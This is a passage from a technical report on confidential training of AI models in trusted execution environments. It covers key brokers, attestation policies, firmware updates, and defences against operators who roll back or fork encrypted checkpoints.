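3. Each party checks the report. It combines its own private key with the chip's public key to get a wrapping key that only it and the chip can compute.
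4. Each party encrypts its data keys and a new secret random value under the wrapping key and sends them to the chip. Vaswani and colleagues call the random value a nonce, although here it has to stay secret. To resume an earlier run, the party also sends the secret value that it supplied to that run.
5. The chip combines the parties' values to derive the checkpoint keys.

If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the parties' secret values, and KDF is a function that derives keys, the chip computes:

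key for saving = KDF(*s*₁,new, *s*₂,new, …; "ck")

key for loading = KDF(*s*₁,old, *s*₂,old, …; "ck")

Neither formula includes a secret from the processor, so a replacement chip can compute the old key after it passes attestation. As long as at least one party chooses a new random value, each resumed run also saves its checkpoints under a new key, which prevents nonce reuse after a crash.

Each encrypted frame begins with its AES-GCM nonce, or initialization vector (IV). For checkpoints, the IV encodes the epoch, the checkpoint number, the processor, the tile and the frame. An epoch here is the period between two resumptions, not a pass over the training data. When a run resumes from a checkpoint, each tile calculates the IVs it expects and rejects any frame with a different one. The run then enters a new epoch and saves its next checkpoints under a new key. The hardware checks each frame's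 authentication tag, but software on the tiles has to check the IVs, because the tag alone can't show that a frame is in the right place.

The run can resume only if every party supplies its old secret value. A hospital can therefore end its participation by refusing. It can also end the whole run by accident if it loses the value and no other copy exists. Each party would have to keep the values for every epoch whose checkpoints it might need. At the example's estimated four failures a day, a 90-day run might resume 360 times, which nobody would want to approve by hand. Each party would probably run an automatic service that checks attestations and sends the values. This service would in effect be the party's own key broker.

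Vaswani and colleagues built the hardware but did not implement secure resumption. They tested one processor on a development board by training ResNet image models with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images. The design requires the startup program to measure the training program after decrypting it, but the prototype did not do this. The design does not guarantee that a checkpoint is the latest one. They say this guarantee would require trusted permanent storage.

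Training the largest of these models took 1,123 seconds with ITX and 1,089 without it. Vaswani and colleagues attribute 96% of the total overhead to starting and stopping the TEE, which would be about half a minute for this model if the same share applies. They expect that overhead to be negligible in runs lasting weeks. A run that restarts four times a day would still lose only about two minutes a day. The tests don't show how long attestation would take across thousands of processors.

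### Exact measurements or signed versions

A broker's policy can list exact measurements or accept any software with a valid signature and a high enough version number. NVIDIA's example policy for FLARE refuses every request by default and releases the disk key only if the CVM has one particular measurement.

An exact list lets the owner review every image that can receive the key, but the owner has to update the list for every new image. The measurement must also be predictable, and NVIDIA warns that a timestamp or random identifier in the kernel's startup options would change it. Accepting signed versions makes updates easier, but anyone who steals the signing key can create an image that the broker will accept.

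The owner doesn't have to use the same rule for every component. It controls the training image and can list its measurements, but it depends on vendors for firmware. The following policy would be a reasonable starting point:

| What the broker checks | Suggested rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training image | Exact measurement, with two people approving each addition | The image handles the run key and all the plaintext |
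| CPU firmware and TDX module | Vendor signature and a minimum version | The owner can't review this software |
| GPU firmware | The vendor's published measurements and a minimum version | The same |
| Security mode | Full confidential mode, with debugging disabled | Debugging can expose protected data |
| Machine identity | A list of machines recorded at installation | A valid TEE elsewhere shouldn't receive the key |
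| Role | The run key only for machines that manage checkpoints | Most hosts need only the keys to their own shards |

A list of machine identities makes replacing a host slower, because someone has to add the new machine. The operator can register spare machines before the run to avoid this delay.

ITX shows how a signed-version rule can keep working after a firmware update. Each board has a permanent identity and another that changes with its firmware. A signed update certificate confirms that the new firmware is acceptable, so the parties don't need to register the board again. In the main text, Vaswani and colleagues have the manufacturer issue this certificate, but in an appendix they have the cloud provider issue it. An owner who distrusts the provider should insist that the manufacturer issue it, because the provider could keep approving firmware with a known flaw.

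### Updating software during a run

A run that lasts for months will probably need a security update before it finishes. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) reported new vulnerabilities in TDX 1.5 after Google reviewed the technology with Intel.

To update the training image, the owner builds the new image, calculates its measurement and adds it to the policy. The run saves a checkpoint and stops, and the hosts restart with the new image. The broker can then release the same run key because the new measurement is in the policy. Once the new image has loaded the old checkpoint and saved one of its own, the owner removes the old measurement. Keeping both measurements until then lets the owner return to the old image if the update fails.

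Firmware is harder to update because the operator has to install it. Intel calls its update process trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, after the hardware and software that the TEE's security depends on. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel releases signed components, operators install them, and customers can use attestation to compare each machine with a signed reference. Intel's specification requires restarting the machine for CPU-level updates.

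The TDX module may soon be easier to replace. *Runtime TDX Module update support*, a series of Linux patches from February 2026, lets the host install a new module while CVMs keep running. At the time, the host's firmware loaded the module at startup, so replacing it required a reboot.

After an update to a running system, Intel's attestation reports can include both the module version that created the CVM and the version in use now. A policy that checks only the current version would accept a CVM that started under a vulnerable module, even though an attacker might have broken into it before the update. A cautious policy requires both versions to be safe, which means restarting CVMs that started under the old module. For a minor flaw, an owner might check only the current version to avoid the interruption.

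Once most machines have the update, the owner should raise the minimum firmware version in the policy. Otherwise, the operator could start a machine with the old firmware, exploit the flaw and obtain the run key. But if the owner raises the minimum before the operator has updated enough machines, the next failure would stop the run. The owner could announce a deadline for the update and, for a serious flaw, pause the run until the machines are ready.

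A policy change affects only future key releases, so a machine that already has the run key can keep using it, even if the owner now considers its firmware unsafe. FLARE's repeated attestation can detect an outdated machine, but an attacker who controls that machine may already have copied the key. After a serious vulnerability, the owner should restart the hosts and create a new run key for later checkpoints.

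### One release per host or per cluster

Only the lead process needs the run key, since it can give the other hosts their shard keys. Releasing the run key to all 1,024 hosts would mean more than 4,000 releases a day if each of the estimated four daily failures restarted the whole cluster.

One release per cluster would mean about four releases a day, few enough for someone to compare them with the failure reports and notice an extra release or one without a matching failure.

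Before giving out shard keys, the lead process would have to verify CPU and GPU reports from the 1,023 other hosts. A bug in the verification code could admit a machine that should have been rejected. The owner could instead have the broker verify every host and issue each one a short-lived certificate. The lead process would accept only hosts with a certificate, and the run key would still go to only one machine. The broker would have to check 1,024 CPU reports and 8,192 GPU reports when the whole cluster restarted, and nobody appears to have published a test at that scale.

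### Broker outages and lost keys

If the broker goes offline, the running machines can continue because they already have their keys. But if a failure during the outage requires a key release, all 8,192 GPUs might have to wait. With four failures a day at random times, there is about a 15% chance of at least one failure during a one-hour outage.

The owner can run several copies of the broker in different places. The copies need the same policy and should share a log. Otherwise, an attacker could use an outdated copy that still accepts old firmware.

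A surviving host can also supply the key. Andrade and colleagues considered sending a key directly from one attested enclave to another, but rejected the idea because both would have to be online. This is less of a problem for a training run, in which 1,023 hosts may survive the failure of one. If the owner gives the run key to two or three trusted roles on separate hosts, any of those roles that survives could pass it to a replacement. The surviving role would have to apply the broker's current policy and record the release. If a power failure stopped every CVM, the key would still have to come from the broker.

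Losing the broker's root key is worse than an outage because that key encrypts the broker's stored copy of the run key. If the running machines are also lost, every checkpoint becomes unreadable. If the run is still active, the lead process has the run key and can send it to a new broker. The owner should have it do so before restarting anything.

A backup can split the root key among several people. In Shamir's secret sharing, a computer chooses a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret *S*:

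*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹ (mod *p*)

The *a* values are random and *p* is a large prime number. Each of *n* people receives the value of *f* at a different nonzero point. Any *k* people can reconstruct the polynomial and recover *S*, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about *S*. With five people and a threshold of three, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key.

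Requiring every party to take part, as ITX does, is much riskier than requiring only some of them. If each of five parties has an independent 5% chance of losing their share, a rule that requires all five shares fails about 23% of the time, while one that requires any three fails about 0.1% of the time. ITX's parties could reduce this risk and keep their right to refuse by splitting their own secret values into backup shares.

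The machine that combines the shares holds the complete key, so it should be an attested CVM or a dedicated security device. The owner should also rehearse the recovery before the run, using a test key and a real encrypted checkpoint.

### A corrupt administrator

An administrator who controls the broker can get the protected key without breaking the broker's encryption. In NVIDIA's documented setup, the command that changes Trustee's policy authenticates the administrator with one private key. Someone with that private key could add the measurement of a malicious image, start that image on a genuine TEE, pass every attestation check and receive the protected key.

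NVIDIA assumes that the broker is secure and doesn't cover its internal protection in the FLARE design. For a valuable model, the owner should require at least two people to approve policy changes and keep the log with a separate organization. The broker can run in its own TEE, with a measured program that rejects changes without at least two signatures. Updates to the broker must follow the same rule, since an administrator could otherwise install a version without the check.

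ITX gives a single administrator less power. Each party checks the attestation itself and contributes part of the checkpoint key, so a corrupt party can't release the key alone. A company training its own model could do the same by splitting the run key between two brokers under different managers. Both brokers would have to approve every restart, and either could stop the run.

### Forged attestation

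All of these procedures assume that an attacker can't forge a TEE's signature. TEE.fail, an attack that researchers disclosed in October 2025, broke that assumption for machines an attacker can physically access. The researchers obtained secrets from TEEs by attaching equipment to the memory bus. Elod notes in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's support forum, that the attack may be able to extract the key a TDX platform uses to certify its attestations.

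With that key, an operator could sign a report stating that the owner's approved image was running in a TEE. The broker would verify the signature and encrypt the run key to the operator's public key. The operator could then read every checkpoint it had saved without attacking the training machines.

A list of approved machines blocks a forged report from an unknown machine, but here the operator has physical access to the approved ones. Limiting and reviewing key releases helps more. The broker could require a person to approve any release that doesn't match a known failure, and it could refuse a second release while the first cluster is still running. The operator could still get around these checks by waiting for a real failure or causing one.

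Physical security therefore remains necessary. The owner can ask an independent party to inspect the machines, lock the racks and record who opens them. Elod asks whether such measures could support recovery after a key leak, what steps Intel requires, and how long verifiers would keep accepting the stolen key. An owner should get these answers before the run starts. After a confirmed forgery, the broker should immediately reject the affected machine and the owner should replace the run key. The attacker can still read any old checkpoints it copied.

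## Detecting an old or duplicated checkpoint

The key broker checks which machines receive the run key, but not which checkpoint they load. An operator can wait for a failure, let the replacement cluster pass attestation, and give it last week's checkpoint. That checkpoint passes every authentication check because the run itself wrote it.

A restart from old but valid state is a rollback. If the operator starts two clusters from the same checkpoint, the run has forked, and both continuations are genuine. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) treats forking as the more general attack, because several copies can give different answers to different people at the same time. Encrypted disks have the same weakness, and ITX does not address it.

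### Why a rollback looks like an ordinary crash

A running CVM can keep hashes in protected memory of everything it has written to disk and compare them with what it reads back. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) calls a rollback during this time an online attack, which the CVM can detect with these hashes. In an offline attack, the operator first crashes the CVM, which erases the hashes. The operator then restores an older copy of the disk, along with the tags stored there, and restarts the CVM.

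If the host presents an old checkpoint, the restarted CVM finds valid data that stops at an earlier point. An ordinary crash can have the same result, since the last writes before a power failure may never reach the disk. Suppose a run has saved checkpoints 41, 42 and 43, and the host presents only 41. Storage would look the same if the run had crashed before it finished saving 42. To tell the two cases apart, the CVM needs a record that survives the restart and that the operator can't rewrite.

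Such a record lets the run detect a rollback, but the run may still have no newer checkpoint to load, in which case the attack becomes a denial of service. Chu and colleagues use the term "rollback resistance" only for systems that also recover, by getting the missing data from another copy.

### What the operator could gain

Most published examples involve other kinds of software. Chu and colleagues describe a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. The operator can make some guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes the same danger for the service that protects Signal users' backup keys with a short PIN.

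*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest documented case to training. A company supplied machine-learning software to a customer and wanted to limit how many models the customer could produce with it. The customer could have exceeded the limit by restoring an earlier state. Gregor and colleagues designed their system to prevent this, but they don't report any attempt to do it. Nobody appears to have published a rollback attack on a large training run, so most of this table is inference.

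| Effect | How it would happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More models than a license allows | The operator restores the state from before the software counted the last one | A documented threat from a real deployment |
| Wasted computing time | The run repeats work it had already finished | Inferred |
| A correction undone | The run resumes from a checkpoint that still contains the error | Inferred. Chu and colleagues note that rollbacks can reopen flaws in patched software |
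| Removed data restored | The run resumes from weights that learned from the data | Inferred |
| A second continuation | Two clusters load the same checkpoint | Forks are well documented for other software, and inferred for training |
| A privacy budget spent twice | The record of past spending goes back along with the weights | Inferred from the password example |

Wasted time is the least useful of these to an attacker. Going back a whole day would waste about 197,000 GPU-hours in the example run, but engineers would see the step count drop. A patient operator could instead hide the latest checkpoint after each real failure, so that the run resumes from the one before it. Each loss would look like an unlucky crash, and with four failures a day, the run would lose another 40 minutes daily, or about 3% of its time.

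An old checkpoint could do more serious harm by undoing a data removal. Suppose a hospital withdraws its records, and the owner restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before it used them. If the operator later supplied one of the checkpoints that the owner had abandoned, the run would resume from weights that the hospital's data had influenced. The training code would not detect this, and the owner might publish the model.

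A fork lets the operator choose which continuation the owner sees. The operator still can't read the weights, because both clusters run inside TEEs. If every save uses a new random key, the two clusters at least avoid reusing a nonce with the same key.

A rollback can make a run that uses differential privacy undercount its privacy loss. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one record, and the privacy budget, ε, is the total privacy loss that the owner allows. By the simplest accounting rule, if each of *k* results has a privacy loss of ε₀, the total loss is at most *k*ε₀. After a rollback, the software repeats steps with fresh noise but counts them only once. Someone who sees *k* noisy versions of the same quantity can average them, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*k*, so averaging 100 versions reduces it to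 a tenth. A partner that receives intermediate models could do this, but an operator with only ciphertext could not.

### The counter protocol

The traditional defense is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can increase but never decrease. Suppose the counter is at 42 when the run saves its next checkpoint:

1. The lead process reads the counter and puts the next value, 43, in the new manifest.
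2. The hosts write the shards, and the lead process then writes the manifest.
3. Once storage has confirmed everything, the lead process increases the counter to 43.
4. After a restart, the new lead process compares the number in the manifest with the counter and rejects the checkpoint if they differ.

If the operator now presents checkpoint 41, the comparison fails. But an accidental crash between steps 2 and 3 also causes a mismatch, because storage contains checkpoint 43 while the counter is still at 42. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) uses this order and acknowledges that its protected program can't restart after such a crash. Increasing the counter first doesn't help, because if the machine then fails before it finishes saving, the counter is at 43 and the newest complete checkpoint is 42. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that the program would then report a rollback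 even though the server is honest.

With the order above, a training run could fall back to checkpoint 42, which still matches the counter. It would then train for another ten minutes and save a second checkpoint numbered 43. Two genuine checkpoints would have the same number, and the operator could present either one. The protected record therefore needs a hash of the manifest as well as a number.

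Hardware counters are also slow and wear out. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that increasing an SGX counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and that its memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. Updating the counter every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in about three days, and updating it every minute would wear it out in two years. Hartono and colleagues list a limit of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes for TPM chips. They chose a counter built into a type of flash storage, which takes about 20 milliseconds per write and allows about 4.3 billion writes.

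None of these limits would be a problem for a run that saves every ten minutes. At that rate, even the SGX counter would last 20 years. A bigger problem is that the hardware may have no suitable counter. Early versions of SGX included trusted counters, but TDX and AMD's SEV do not, according to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025). The SGX counters were also easy to lose. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the BIOS battery deleted them.

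### Leaving the counter behind

A counter inside one machine fails for the same reason as a sealing key, because a replacement host doesn't have it. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, showed that moving a program without its counter lets an attacker bypass the protection. Their fork attack works as follows:

1. The program starts on machine A, saves its state as version 1 and sets A's counter to 1.
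2. The operator moves the program to machine B, where it continues and saves versions 2, 3 and 4 using B's counter.
3. The operator restarts the program on A with version 1. A's counter is still at 1, so the program accepts the old state, and two copies are now running.

The rollback attack instead relies on the counter starting over on the new machine. The program runs on machine A until it reaches, say, version 4, and then moves to machine B. The next time it saves its state, it creates a counter on B that starts at 1. The operator then restarts the program on B and supplies version 1 from A. Because the version number matches B's counter, the program accepts the old state and loses everything it has done since.

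Alder and colleagues prevent both attacks by moving the counter's value along with the program. Software on A deletes the old counter and waits for the hardware to confirm the deletion before sending the value to B. B adds this value to its own new counter as an offset. The value therefore can't go down, and A can't restart from its old state.

This works for planned moves, but not when A has failed, because a failed machine can't delete its counter or send the value. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes software that prevents duplicate copies during a move, but it has the same limitation because the program must export its state first. A training run mostly replaces hosts after failures, so its record has to be outside the host from the start.

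### Keeping the record on other machines

Brandenburger and colleagues have a program's clients keep the record. Each client stores a small, fixed amount of information about the operations it has seen and sends it with its next request. If the server divides the clients between two copies of the program, it can never reunite them without at least one client noticing. The clients must trust one another, and they may need another way to communicate to discover a permanent split. A training run has few natural clients, and its hosts could all lose their memory at once, so the owner would need a monitoring machine elsewhere.

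ROTE replaces the hardware counter with counters in enclaves on several machines. For each update, a program sends the new value to the group, and after a restart it asks the group for the latest value. If *f* machines may be compromised and *u* may be unreachable, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines, and each update must reach *f* + *u* + 1 of them. Any two sets of that size share at least *f* + 1 machines, so at least one honest machine knows the latest value. With *f* = *u* = 1, the group has four machines and each update needs three. Updates took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat ROTE only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. An operator that owns all of the machines might be able to do that, which is a good reason to place some of them elsewhere.

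Nimble keeps an append-only ledger. Ordinary cloud storage holds the full ledger, while small programs called endorsers keep only its latest entry in TEE memory. To read the latest entry, a client sends a random number, and each endorser signs it together with the entry. The client accepts the answer if a majority of endorsers signed it. The random number prevents the storage operator from replaying an old answer, and the endorsers have no function for reverting to an earlier entry.

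Angel and colleagues measured Nimble at up to 50,000 requests per second, at about 3 milliseconds each, with storage in memory. With Microsoft's Azure Table storage, it handled about 3,000 writes per second at 30 milliseconds each. Nimble lets a provider replace endorsers without losing the record. But if a majority of endorsers fail at once, the service must either stop or give up its guarantee.

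CRISP encrypts the program's files and uses one local counter. It can cover many writes with a single counter increase to avoid waiting after each one, but an attacker can then roll back any writes the counter doesn't yet cover. A program can use CRISP to confirm that the counter covers its writes before it continues. Hartono and colleagues report a minor slowdown for an identity service. The owner has to trust the counter device and whoever set it up.

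Rollbaccine copies the disk itself. A driver in the CVM sends every write to at least one other CVM. The driver waits for a reply only when the file system has marked the write as one that must survive a crash, and sends other writes in the background. After a restart, the driver gets the latest hashes from the most up-to-date machine and replaces any old data on the local disk. If the operator attacks all the machines together, Rollbaccine still detects the rollback but can't recover.

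| System | Where the record is | What the owner has to trust | Measured cost | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client memory (Brandenburger and colleagues) | With the program's users | All of the users | 2 to 28% lower throughput than SGX alone | Detects it |
| ROTE | In enclaves on several machines | That the attacker can't reset the whole group | 1 to 2 ms per update on a local network | Detects it |
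| Nimble | In a majority of endorsers | The TEEs that run the endorsers | About 3 ms, or 30 ms for writes to Azure Table | Detects it |
| CRISP | In a counter device | The device and its installation | About 20 ms per increase | Detects it and stops |
| Rollbaccine | In copies of the disk on other CVMs | The TEEs and a service that tracks which machines are current | Up to 19% in most tests, but 71% of throughput for a mail server workload | Recovers if an up-to-date copy survives |

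These figures come from different programs on different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Chu and colleagues compared two of the systems, Rollbaccine and Nimble, directly on the file system HDFS. Rollbaccine was 208 times faster on a workload with many writes when Nimble protected each write separately. Adapting HDFS to Nimble took three person-months, while Rollbaccine needed no changes to HDFS.

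### Why checkpoints are easier to protect

The example run needs to protect one new manifest every ten minutes, rather than a database's stream of small writes. The manifest contains a hash for every shard, so a 32-byte hash of the manifest covers all 14 TB. The run would add 144 entries a day to its record, fewer than Nimble can write in a tenth of a second. Even at 30 milliseconds per entry, an update would take 0.005% of the checkpoint interval, and the GPUs would keep training during it.

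Rollbaccine solves a harder problem than this run has. It would send another 14 TB to a second machine for every checkpoint, and it protects a disk that belongs to one machine, whereas the run's 1,024 hosts share a file system. The owner can instead keep a small protected record and occasionally store a second copy of a checkpoint with another company. The record lets the owner detect a rollback, and the second copy limits how much work the run loses if the operator refuses to return the newest files.

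The key broker is a sensible place for the record because a restarted cluster has to contact it anyway. Gregor and colleagues built a service for SGX programs that releases keys after attestation and stores a hash of each program's current files. The program updates the hash whenever it closes a file or exits. In the service's strict mode, a program that didn't exit properly can restart only after a board of approvers changes the policy. A run with four failures a day would need four votes a day, so the broker needs to handle ordinary crashes automatically.

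The design by Angel and colleagues writes the data to ordinary storage first, then adds its hash and sequence number to the ledger. If a crash occurs between the two steps, storage is exactly one entry ahead of the ledger. The restarted program verifies the signature on the newer data and finishes adding it to the ledger. If the original ledger request was only delayed and arrives later, the ledger rejects it, because each request includes the position it is meant to fill.

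For a training run, the lead process would send the manifest's hash to the broker after storage had confirmed the manifest, and would delete the previous checkpoint only after receiving a signed confirmation. If the cluster crashed before the broker recorded checkpoint 44, the new cluster could present 44 with proof that it follows 43, and the broker would record it. The operator could instead hide 44 and force a restart from 43. It could do the same by crashing the run a little earlier, so no freshness check can protect work that the run hasn't yet recorded.

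Using the broker in this way makes an outage more disruptive, because new checkpoints stay unrecorded until it ends. If the broker is offline for an hour and the whole cluster fails near the end, storage may contain six checkpoints that the broker has not recorded. The one-entry rule allows only the first of them, so someone would have to approve a later one or the run would lose up to an hour of work.

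### Going back on purpose

Training teams sometimes deliberately return to a checkpoint from before a problem appeared and continue with different data or settings. For example, the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, may suddenly rise and stay high, or an evaluation may show that the model has become worse at something important. A broker that accepts only the latest checkpoint would prevent this kind of restart.

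An administrator can't safely solve this by switching off the check or resetting the counter, because an attacker could use the same bypass. Burke and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when the protected record covers only the current state and not the list of older versions. When an administrator looks for a version to restore, the operator can present an outdated list with a valid old signature and steer the administrator toward a version that the owner has since banned.

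The REBOUND system treats a deliberate rollback as a new event in the history. A trusted service called a reference monitor handles every change of state. To roll back, an administrator names the earlier version and gives a reason. The monitor checks the request against a policy, restores the version and adds the decision to a tamper-evident log. The counter keeps increasing, and the latest protected record covers the whole history, including the list of versions that nobody may restore.

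Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases in GitLab. It added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones. After 100 releases, updates and rollbacks took 0.5 to 1 second per object, and looking up an entry took less than 13 milliseconds. They didn't test it on training checkpoints. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every ten minutes would create 12,960 of them, but the extra time should still be small compared with the interval between checkpoints.

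The ban on old versions matters a lot for training because the operator may secretly keep copies of checkpoints that the owner deletes. The owner has to delete most of them, since keeping all 12,960 would take 181 PB. When the run deletes a checkpoint, the broker should record that no cluster may resume from it. After data is removed, the same rule should cover every checkpoint trained on it.

Some records, such as how much of the privacy budget a run has spent, must not be rolled back with the weights, because restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't erase what people have already seen. The broker should keep this record separately and never reduce the amount spent. It should also record the spending for each interval before training on that interval starts. Otherwise, an operator could crash the cluster just before it reported its spending. With four crashes and 144 intervals a day, counting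 the repeated intervals again would use up the budget about 3% faster.

### When the host offers checkpoint 41

Suppose checkpoints 41, 42 and 43 exist and the cluster fails. The operator starts a replacement and gives it checkpoint 41. The new lead process passes attestation and sends the broker the hash of the manifest it has received. The broker's log might then develop like this:

| Entry | Event | Checkpoint that a new cluster may load |
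|---|---|---|
| 101 | The run saves checkpoint 41 | 41 |
| 102 | The run saves checkpoint 42 | 42 |
| 103 | The run saves checkpoint 43 | 43 |
| 104 | A new cluster asks for 41, and the broker refuses | 43 |
| 105 | Two engineers approve a return to 41 because of a loss spike | 41 |
| 106 | The new cluster starts from 41 | None while this cluster is active |
| 107 | The cluster saves checkpoint 44, which follows 41 | 44, once this cluster has stopped |

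Without entry 105, the host would have to produce checkpoint 43. If it claimed 43 was lost, the broker would alert the owner, who could fetch the second copy or approve an older checkpoint. The owner might accept one lost checkpoint as an accident, but repeated losses would show up in the log.

Entry 105 contains the hash of manifest 41, the reason and both engineers' signatures. It also withdraws checkpoints 42 and 43, so the operator can't bring the abandoned branch back later. The engineers may still want to study those checkpoints to find the cause of the spike. The broker could let a test machine read them without letting it add to the run's history.

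To enforce its decision, the broker can either give the lead process the run key and rely on the attested software to load only the approved checkpoint, or keep the run key and release only the key to that checkpoint. The second method is safer because a compromised lead process wouldn't get the keys to every old checkpoint. The broker would have to wrap a new key at each save, but the lead process already contacts it then.

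### Two clusters and one checkpoint

The log above would not by itself stop a fork. Suppose two clusters, A and B, both request checkpoint 43. It is the latest checkpoint, and both clusters run the approved image on genuine hardware, so both requests pass every check described so far.

Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, explain why the broker can't just keep a list of active clusters and refuse B while A is running. The operator controls the network, so when A stops answering, the broker can't tell whether A has crashed or the operator has cut it off. If the broker admits B, both clusters may be running. If it waits for an answer from A, a real crash would block the run forever.

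The system solves this with leases. A lease lets a program run for a limited time, and the program has to keep renewing it. Added code inside the enclave checks the lease every second and before any system call that could reveal or save the program's state. A new copy that requests the lease too early has to shut down. If the old copy misses its deadline and a new copy has taken over the lease, the old copy shuts down. The system needs a trusted source of time, since an operator who could slow a program's clock could keep it running after its lease expired.

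Leases lasting a few seconds suit a web service, but a training run could use longer ones. With a ten-minute lease, a replacement cluster might wait up to ten minutes after each failure, or 40 minutes a day if there are four failures. A one-minute lease would reduce that to four minutes a day, but a two-minute broker outage would then stop a healthy run. A cluster can avoid most of the waiting by releasing its lease when it detects a failure. The full delay would then apply only when the lead process disappeared.

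Epochs protect the checkpoint history without relying on a clock. The broker increases the epoch number each time it lets a cluster start, and it accepts new manifests only from the current epoch. Suppose cluster A starts in epoch 7 and the operator pauses it. After A's lease expires, the broker admits cluster B in epoch 8. If the operator then resumes A, A may train for a while before it checks its lease, but the broker will reject its next checkpoint because it is from epoch 7. Rollbaccine similarly gives every restarted machine a new identity, even on the same hardware, and excludes the old identity from the new group.

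An epoch check works only if the recipient performs it, so a customer who receives a model directly from A has to ask the broker whether A's epoch is still current. Leases limit how long an outdated cluster can produce such results, so a run that releases models or spends a privacy budget should use both leases and epochs. If checkpoints are a run's only important output, epochs alone may be enough, and without leases a broker outage would not stop the training.

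### Protecting the broker's own record

All of this fails if an attacker can roll back the broker. If the broker runs in a TEE on the operator's machines, the operator can restore an old copy of its log, in which checkpoint 41 is still the latest. The operator can also start a second broker and direct each cluster to a different one.

Gregor and colleagues protect their service with a hardware counter that it uses only when it starts and stops. At startup, the number in the service's database must equal the counter. The service then increases the counter, so a second copy would find a mismatch and exit. During an orderly shutdown, the service updates the number in the database to match the counter again. This avoids the delay and wear of frequent counter updates, but after a crash the two numbers don't match and the service can't restart on its own. Gregor and colleagues treat every crash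 as a possible attack and expect another instance to take over.

For a large run, a group of brokers under separate management would be more practical. With three brokers, at least two would have to confirm each new entry and each answer about the latest checkpoint. Any two pairs share at least one broker, so if all three are honest, no pair can confirm an old entry as the latest. The run can continue if one broker fails.

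Restoring a broker from a backup is also a rollback, even when an honest administrator does it after a disk failure. The restored log may be missing recent checkpoints, bans and privacy charges. Before the broker releases another key, the administrator should compare its log with the other brokers' copies and add any missing entries. If no other copy survives, the owner has to decide which checkpoint to trust based on the remaining evidence, such as signed confirmations that the monitoring system saved.

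## Restoring a run from encrypted shards

Once the broker has decided which checkpoint a new cluster may load, the cluster has to decrypt 14 TB of ciphertext and resume training from it. Nobody appears to have published an account of a confidential restart at this scale, so the sequence of steps below combines the designs from earlier sections with what companies report about restarting ordinary runs.

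1. Attest the replacement hosts. The CPU and GPU reports must satisfy the broker's policy.
2. Obtain the key. The broker must have closed the old cluster's epoch before it releases anything.
3. Accept the manifest. It must decrypt correctly, and its hash must match the broker's record.
4. Read and verify the shards. Every chunk that the manifest lists must be there, with a valid tag.
5. Load the state under the new parallel layout. Every part of every tensor must arrive, and GPUs that hold the same weights must hold identical bits.
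6. Restore the data position. It must belong to the same training step as the weights.
7. Take a test step. The loss must agree with a recorded value before the run saves anything new.

A host can pass attestation even if its GPU calculates wrongly. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on training two language models, recommends stress-testing every node before it joins a run. The owner can test spare hosts in advance, which also shortens the restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that getting replacement machines could take five minutes if the job first returned all its GPUs to the company's cloud. Keeping a few GPUs in reserve removed most of that delay.

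Ordinary training software uses marker files to recognize a complete checkpoint. PyTorch writes a metadata file after all the shards are safely stored, according to a comment in the Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.checkpoint.manager*. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes a mark that stays on a checkpoint directory until the save is complete, and the software skips marked directories when it resumes. An operator can create or delete such files, so a confidential run can use them to find candidate checkpoints but has to rely on the manifest to confirm that a checkpoint is complete.

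Valid tags don't prove that the run saved the right data. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that published checkpoints of one Pythia language model contained the weights of a different version of the model. The files had the right sizes and loaded normally, and only a comparison of content hashes exposed the mistake. Encrypted copies of the same shard differ, so the training program should hash each shard before encrypting it and put that hash in the encrypted manifest too.

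### Loading the state and the data position

Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance's software loads a checkpoint under a new layout. Each process reads the description of the saved tensors and plans which pieces to load. A coordinator collects these plans, removes duplicate reads and sends back the final versions. Processes that finish loading wait for the rest. In a confidential run, the coordinator could decrypt the manifest once and send each process its plan along with the keys to the shards in that plan, so no host would receive keys it didn't need.

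The data position can take longer to restore than the model. ByteDance's data loader saves buffers of samples it has read but not yet used. If the number of data-parallel groups changes, the software has to split or merge these buffers without dropping or repeating a sample. When Wan and colleagues moved a 70-billion-parameter model from 2,400 to 4,800 GPUs, loading took 62 seconds for the model and optimizer alone, but 401 seconds with the data loader and other CPU state. The buffers contain training data, as much as 20 GB in text-to-video training, so they need the same encryption as the weights.

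### The test step

Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, proposes that after loading a checkpoint, the run make one forward pass, compare the loss with the value recorded at the save, and fall back to an older checkpoint if they disagree. This tests the weights but not the optimizer's averages. To test both, the run can take a full training step and compare the next loss with the failed run's logs, if that run got far enough to log that step.

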